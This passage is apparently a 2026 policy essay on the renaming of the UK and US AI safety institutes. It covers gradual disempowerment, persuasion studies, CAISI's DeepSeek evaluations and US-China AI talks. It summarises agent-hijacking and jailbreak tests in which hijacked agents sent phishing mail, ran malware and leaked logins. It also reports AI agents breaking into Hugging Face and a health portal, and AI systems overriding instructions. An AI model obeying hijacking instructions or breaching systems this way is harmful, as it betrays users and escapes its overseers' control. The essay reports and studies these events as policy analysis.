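The argument about culture is more speculative. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and even consumed most songs, news and political arguments, harmful ideas could spread without human followers and change faster than people learn to resist them.

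Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, so when people lose influence in one area, such as the economy, they can lose it in others. This could weaken the checks that, in theory, let a government correct the economy and voters correct the government. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people live comfortably but decide little, from a severe one, in which they cannot afford food or energy because AI companies outbid them for land and electricity.

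### A state that needs its taxpayers less

An example with invented figures shows the role of taxes. Suppose a government raises £70 of every £100 in tax from workers, through their wages and what they buy. It has selfish reasons to run good schools and hospitals, because sick or untrained workers pay less tax. It also needs people to collect the taxes, police the streets and serve in the army, and any of them can refuse an order.

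In one hypothetical scenario, companies hand most paid work to AI systems over 20 years. By the end, workers provide £20 of every £100 of government revenue, and a few very profitable companies provide the other £80. Total revenue has doubled, and ministers use some of it to pay every household a monthly income. The policy is humane, and voters like it.

The finance ministry then has to choose between more money for technical colleges and cheaper electricity for data centres. The colleges used to pay for themselves by raising wages, but now they bring in almost nothing, while losing one large company would leave the budget short. Ministers choose the data centres, and keep making similar choices. Citizens can no longer threaten to strike, because few of them have jobs. They can still vote, but every party needs the same companies to stay in the country and fund the household payments. If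 AI systems also do most police and military work, fewer people can refuse an unjust order.

Nobody has attacked the country in this example, and every AI system has done what its owner asked. The household payments dealt with the lost wages but left people dependent on a government that has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden.

Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence is the rentier state, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue and so has less need to tax its people or answer to them. The comparison is suggestive, but there are counterexamples. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Pensioners in rich countries tend to pay less tax than workers, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that elections may matter less than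 a state's everyday need for its citizens' cooperation. No state has ever stopped needing nearly all of its people at once, so history cannot settle the dispute.

The argument also depends on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress. If progress stopped at systems that still needed a lot of human help, most people would keep their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely their outcome is or when it might happen, so the argument is better as a reason to collect data than as a forecast.

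### Why model tests miss it

Suppose AISI tests a model that companies use for bookkeeping, and it passes because it is accurate, refuses to help with fraud, and does only what its users ask. Thousands of companies then replace their bookkeepers with it, perhaps encouraged by AISI's favourable report. A good test result can therefore speed up the replacement of human workers that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

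The test misses this because it covers one model, and the effect depends on how many organisations use such models, what they use them for, and what happens to the people who did the work before. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes a similar point about gradual loss of control, which it describes as unintentional and involving many AI systems, with no single decisive event. Testing more models, or testing them earlier, would therefore not help much, because much of the work of managing this risk would have to happen after release, by attending to how society uses AI and whether people's needs are still met.

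### What AISI still studies

AISI's research on persuasion comes closest to this subject. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, AISI staff and university researchers had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 AI models. The researchers told the model to persuade the person to take one side on one of 707 political issues, and measured the person's agreement before and after on a 100-point scale.

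The models' persuasive power came mostly from how people trained and instructed them. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and the best instructions increased it by 27%, to an average shift of 10.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than one point. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained a month later. The most persuasive approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The most important finding for the balance of power is that, with extra training, a small model that could run on a laptop was about as persuasive as a much larger commercial model, so large AI companies will not be the only ones with this ability.

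*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

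These are the kind of tests that Kulveit and colleagues ask for, and AISI has done them on a scale few others could afford. But the participants were paid, and the effect outside the laboratory may depend on whether people are willing to have long political conversations, as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* acknowledges. The experiments also show what a model can do when someone tells it to persuade, not how much political influence chatbots already have. Another AISI study, published in September 2025, addressed that influence more directly by looking at how people use AI to find political information.

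AISI's persuasion research continued after the renaming. In December 2025, the institute announced in *How do AI models persuade?* that the first persuasion study had been published in the journal *Science*, and the comparison with debaters came out the following year. One reason may be that persuasion fits a security remit, because it is easy to imagine a foreign government or a fraudster using it, whereas no comparable actor is behind the decline of bookkeeping. The new name may therefore favour research on social effects that someone could cause deliberately, which would leave out most structural risks.

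AISI has also studied people's emotional ties to chatbots. In September 2024, it published research on whether people want AI systems to be more human-like. For its December 2025 trends report, it surveyed British adults and found that about a third had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year. This survey is closer to monitoring than the persuasion experiments are, and repeating it every year with the same questions would show whether people were coming to rely on AI for company.

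The societal resilience team covers some of the remaining subjects, and the systemic safety grants funded research on workplaces and disinformation. But most of this work consists of single studies, which cannot show a trend.

### What nobody in the institutes measures

The first six indicators in this table are adapted from the list Kulveit and colleagues propose. The last follows from the example of the state and its taxes.

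| Indicator | Who has something close to it |
|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | Statistical offices |
| AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital | No standard measure |
| Major company decisions and spending left to AI | No regular public source |
| Share of popular media made mainly by AI | Occasional research estimates |
| Number and depth of people's relationships with chatbots | AISI's survey; developers' reports |
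| Complexity of new laws, and AI's part in writing them | No regular public source |
| Share of tax that comes from workers | Tax authorities |

Statistical offices already publish the first indicator, but it could give a late warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. The indicator can also fall for other reasons, such as companies moving jobs abroad. To tell the causes apart, statisticians would need to know which companies had handed work to AI and what had happened to their staff.

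Some developers publish reports on how people use their chatbots, and no one else can see those conversations in bulk. But each company sees only its own users, chooses what to publish, and cannot tell from a conversation whether the user's employer has stopped hiring. A statistical office could make these reports more useful by asking all the large developers for the same figures.

British regulators can demand information, but they mostly look for broken rules. Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the Lords in October 2025 that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. An employer who replaces staff with software often breaks no rule, and neither does a minister who asks a chatbot to draft a bill. Some areas have no clear regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute listed employment, recruitment and much of the public sector as examples, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s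 ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*.

Bengio's International AI Safety Report covers labour market effects, but it summarises existing research, so it cannot fill gaps in the data. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that ministers had announced no plan to deal with the full range of risks in the report.

In the United States, the center's duty to assess the adoption of foreign AI systems is meant to track international competition. Its remit does not require it to examine whether Americans are losing influence over their own institutions.

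### Whether the institutes should do it

Defenders of the reframing can fairly say that monitoring structural risks was never the institutes' job. DSIT's 2023 paper listed damage to democracy and to trust in institutions among the things to look for, but it described tests of models and did not propose tracking wages or tax receipts. The renaming therefore did not end any such monitoring, but it made AISI less likely to take on the work later, especially after its website dropped "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability".

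A testing laboratory also seems the wrong place for most structural monitoring. AISI hires people who can break a model's safeguards or study its internal workings, but that work needs economists and survey specialists who ask the same questions for decades. Because of AISI's links with the intelligence agencies, many people would also object if it recorded what they read and which chatbots they confided in. Kulveit and colleagues themselves warn that a state with more power over culture could become less accountable to its citizens.

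The political objection is also serious. Republicans had attacked the American institute over its work on bias. Research on who should own the profits of AI, or how to tax them, would probably cause a bigger fight. In Britain, the ministers who fund AISI also want companies to build data centres, and they might not welcome a report that such investment reduces voters' power. Government statisticians are better protected, because the UK Statistics Authority answers directly to Parliament.

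The strongest reason to involve AISI is that it sees new models early. It could tell statisticians which kinds of work AI is likely to take over next, so they could start measuring before the change. Narayan, the AI minister, described a similar role when he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AISI complements regulators with its knowledge of models before deployment. Advising statisticians would require a few economists and a formal agreement with the statistical office, and AISI could keep its security remit. The planned AI Economics Institute might be a natural partner, if ministers let it study who gains and loses power as well as how much the economy grows.

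### The human rights committee's proposal

On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a parliamentary committee of MPs and peers from several parties, went much further in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. It called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single independent regulator with power to punish companies. It pointed out that existing regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones.

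According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the new body would test systems, approve high-risk uses in advance and order companies to withdraw systems posing unacceptable risks. AISI would remain separate and gain a legal basis, and developers would have to submit powerful new models to it. The committee also wanted to ban the development of systems so powerful that they might escape human control.

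Safety advocates would gain compulsory testing, and ethics groups would gain new protection against discrimination and unfair automated decisions. The committee also considered risks beyond present harms. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the committee cited OpenAI's July 2026 security incident as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions.

The proposal would help less with structural risk. The committee wants the law to classify each AI system by how dangerous it is, and a bookkeeping program would presumably count as low risk no matter how many companies used it. The committee also wants people to be able to challenge decisions that AI makes about them, but nobody in the example of the state and its taxes could identify a decision that had violated their rights. Still, the new body would have a duty to monitor AI's harms and risks in every sector,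 so it could collect the indicators that no existing regulator covers.

Several groups prefer the current arrangement. In a Lords debate in June, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing ones to apply shared principles, balanced against their duties to support growth. Computer Weekly reports that regulators have told the committee they would rather coordinate better than give way to one body. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warned that a central regulator might not understand how differently hospitals and law firms use AI. This objection is reasonable for errors in medical software but weaker for structural risk, which is hard to see from inside any one sector.

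The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that with a wait-and-see approach the government would notice growing risks too late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*. Ministers had until 14 November to reply but made no commitments by then, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The charity and other organisations have since written to the prime minister to complain.

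## Did the change tie AI safety to geopolitical rivalry?

In the United States, the change openly tied AI safety to geopolitical rivalry. Lutnick made assessing "adversary" systems one of the center's duties, and its main public assessments since then cover models from a Chinese company, DeepSeek. There is much less evidence of this in Britain. But American officials and some safety advocates spoke of AI as a race with China before either institute changed its name. In 2026 the United States and China also revived their talks on the dangers of AI, mostly because an American model had alarmed them both.

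### The argument from rivalry

Critics of the reframing worry about what a government rewards its testers for. Their argument has three steps:

1. A body whose job is to secure national dominance has a reason to look for threats in foreign models, and to stress faults that domestic models may share.
2. It also has a reason to go easy on domestic models, because a damning report would help a rival.
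3. Once officials describe AI as a race, any limit that both sides might accept looks like giving up a lead. The treaties and joint limits that many safety advocates want become harder to propose.

The last step matters most to safety advocates. If an AI system escaped human control, it would make little difference to the victims which country had built it.

### The DeepSeek evaluations

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the center to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish its findings. The first report came out on 30 September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The center used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), including public ones and others it had built with universities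 and federal agencies.

- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
- The center tried to hijack AI agents by giving them malicious instructions that conflicted with the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely to obey than agents running on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.
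- With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

A company choosing a model for its customer service would want to know most of this. But NIST and Lutnick claimed more than the results support. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, based on one American model out of four. Its summary gave the hijacking result only as a ratio, so readers can't tell how often American agents were hijacked. The center reported how often models repeated one government's propaganda, but not any other government's. Outsiders also can't easily repeat tests that use private benchmarks, although keeping the questions private stops developers from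 training their models on them.

Lutnick said the report showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but the center had tested models from one Chinese company and none from France or Canada. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the label "adversary AI", which treats a commercial developer like a hostile state.

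The jailbreaking result is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the company cannot take back a copy that turns out to be dangerous. The center also found that these models were much worse at cyber tasks. Lutnick presented both results as reasons to prefer American products, but for a safety advocate the cyber result is a reason to worry less about DeepSeek's models, since a weak model with poor safeguards may be less dangerous than a powerful one with better safeguards.

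The center evaluated another of the company's models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, according to NIST, and published its assessment the following month.

### What it published about American models

Under its old name, the center published joint reports with AISI on pre-release tests of two American models, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It does not appear to have published a comparable report on an American model since June 2025. The first DeepSeek report included American models, but only for comparison.

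The Action Plan's instructions explain this better than the center's access to models does. They told the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models and, in NIST's summary, to "collaborate with" leading American developers. Access could account for some of it without any political motive. The center can download an open model and write about it without asking anyone, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American model, and companies share less if they expect an embarrassing report. However, access doesn't explain the case of gpt-oss, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

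So the center's public reports treated the two countries' models differently. Its private testing may not have, because it also agreed in May 2026 to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The wider administration also restricted American companies. Its June 2026 order on foreign access led Anthropic to take its newest models offline.

Incidents in 2026 showed that a public focus on foreign models can miss risks from American ones. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's models, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. By then the center had stopped publishing assessments of any country's models.

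AISI's record is quite different. Kyle told it to test models from any country, and its most awkward published findings are about American models. This is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because Britain has no large independent developer of its own to protect, and its best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

### The Paris declaration

About 60 countries, including China, signed the declaration at the end of the Paris summit in February 2025. It called for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical and safe. Britain and the United States did not sign. A British government spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. In his speech at the summit, Vance warned other governments against AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes. Kyle announced AISI's new name three days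 after the summit ended.

Britain, the United States and China had all signed a statement about the risks of AI at Bletchley, fifteen months before the Paris summit. China also signed the Paris statement, but Britain and the United States, which had the leading government testers, did not. This was a setback for anyone who hoped the rivals would agree on limits.

But the declaration was a weak limit, because it was not binding and said little about catastrophic risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has often warned of such risks, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Britain's explanation for not signing is consistent with either too little concern for safety or a wish for stronger language on security. The American motive is clearer, because Vance objected to heavy regulation in general.

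### Rivalry before the renamings

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, more than two years before either renaming. Many safety advocates came to support the policy. A government can count chips more easily than it can monitor software, and a country that cannot buy enough chips will take longer to train the most powerful models. Supporters hoped the delay would give American developers time to make their systems safer.

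Amodei argued in terms of rivalry. In October 2024 he proposed that a coalition of democracies use a lead in AI to gain a decisive advantage over its adversaries, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for cooperation. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's success unsettled American investors, he published an essay defending export controls. He added that he did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, a distinction Lutnick did not make in his later remarks. Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, so he had a commercial interest in the policy.

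Other advocates objected to the 2024 proposal. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that nobody would win such a race, because neither side knew how to control the systems it was trying to build. Safety advocates were therefore already divided about China when Kyle and Lutnick made their announcements.

President Biden had also connected the American institute to competition while it still had "safety" in its name. His October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security was meant to keep the United States ahead in AI, and it made the institute the main point of contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models. The next month the institute launched a task force on national security testing with other agencies, including the defence and energy departments. China was not among the Network's founding members that November.

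Export controls had already hindered talks with China about AI safety before the institutes were renamed. American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI risks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, citing four people who attended, that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials tended to see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". The American institute had "safety" in its name at the time, but that did not overcome the suspicion.

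### Military use and lower standards

Rivalry could also lead governments to accept less reliable systems for their own armed forces. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised this concern on the day Britain renamed its institute. She saw AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence. She said such models have security weaknesses and that an adversary might extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed the prospect of AISI investigating these risks, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to the models being approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships.

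That April, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) broadened the objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, arguing that loosening safety standards to beat China could make the United States less secure.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, helped establish the practice of asking first how much risk society will accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks that people accept in everyday life. Engineers then have to show that a particular system, in a particular use, stays below the limit. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure the risk and others should decide what is acceptable. The United States followed much of this approach during the Cold War, when it was in a more dangerous arms race than the present one.

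Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and safety organisations have abandoned this order and test a model's general capabilities without first settling what it will be used for or how often it may fail. Some promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but don't define the term or give a number. An army that relies on such tests in the hope of gaining an advantage over China could put into service a system with hidden weaknesses that Chinese hackers could exploit.

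Safety engineers grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. The lowest grade allows failure in 1% to 10% of cases, and the highest in no more than 0.01%. If we count each malicious request in the DeepSeek figures as a case where a model's safeguards are needed, the American models' 8% would fall in the lowest grade. The comparison is loose because the grades apply to a specific system in a specific setting. Still, a model can be far more secure than its Chinese competitor without being nearly secure enough for a weapon or a power station.

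Khlaaf and Myers West's best evidence comes from the US Defense Department. Its Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for defence, took the capabilities approach and ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The navy's chief information officer, meanwhile, had warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. In February 2026 the department penalised Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons, which also supports the argument.

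They accurately describe AISI as another body that tests general capabilities, but the criticism fits AISI less well. DSIT said in 2023 that AISI would not certify any system as safe, and AISI has published major faults in every leading model it tested. Khlaaf could answer that the danger lies in what defence officials do with the results in private, which nobody outside government can check. AISI would also find it hard to meet her demand for distance from industry, because it sees unreleased models only when the companies agree.

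Khlaaf and Myers West are least persuasive on loss of control, which they treat as a speculative fear that companies use to justify haste. There was little evidence against that view in April 2025, but the agents that attacked outside organisations in 2026 make it harder to defend. Khlaaf and Myers West's argument about military standards does not depend on that view, because a safety advocate who takes loss of control seriously has even more reason to object to unreliable AI in weapons.

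### Security as common ground

Rivals have sometimes cooperated on security because they were afraid of each other. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that summer. Neither government had to trust the other very much, as long as it believed that an accident would hurt it too.

There has been one similar agreement on AI. In November 2024, a few months after the failed talks in Switzerland, the American and Chinese governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest at first.

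That changed in the spring of 2026, when officials in Washington and Beijing saw Anthropic's Mythos as a possible cyberweapon. The Los Angeles Times reported that their shared alarm had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. One expert told the newspaper that there was still "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. Within days, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety.

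*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that by July former officials were defending the talks on security grounds, saying that discussing safety with China would give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. This motive gives a suspicious government a reason to keep attending, though safety advocates might prefer a more cooperative one.

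The United States and China held their first AI session in September, during their eighth round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. On 25 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' versions of the announcement, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government wrote "AI".

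The details were missing. In October, the China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He gave the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. It was unclear whether an attack between these two thresholds, like the one on Hugging Face, would lead to a call.

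### What the talks had produced by December 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plans in November. He said in a speech that the two sides expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans must take part in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that none of the written statements included the agreement. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

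| Announced | Public result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits | One session in September; Bessent promised to advance it in Shenzhen |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in principle; no published threshold or contact point |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | An American expectation; no published exchange |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's account of the leaders' talks; no text |

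The published results are therefore mostly promises. Some of the work may be confidential, and two months is a short time for governments that distrust each other. But in Shenzhen Xi called for closer coordination to make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His officials had reportedly brushed that subject aside in 2024.

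Meanwhile, the rivalry continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Bessent's argument that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), citing CBS News, reported that Trump, back in Washington, said that the two countries could build safeguards together and also that "Whoever wins SI wins". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would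 allow.

The US and Chinese armed forces were also talking more. They met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. A memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet again within days, for the fourth time that year.

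The renamed institutes played little part in any of this. The Treasury secretary spoke for the American side, the first session was part of a trade negotiation, and Mythos created the urgency. But the institutes could matter if the channel opens. Someone has to judge whether a Chinese warning about a runaway agent is serious, and Triolo suggested that existing safety institutes might supply the technical staff. The American center has the right expertise, but it also has an official duty to look for hidden threats in Chinese systems, so Chinese officials might hesitate to tell it about a weakness in one of those systems. A body more clearly devoted to safety would probably have been easier to talk to.

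Safety advocates who want a mutual halt have gained the least. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He held similar views about regulation before his officials renamed the center, and presumably would still hold them if it had remained a safety institute.
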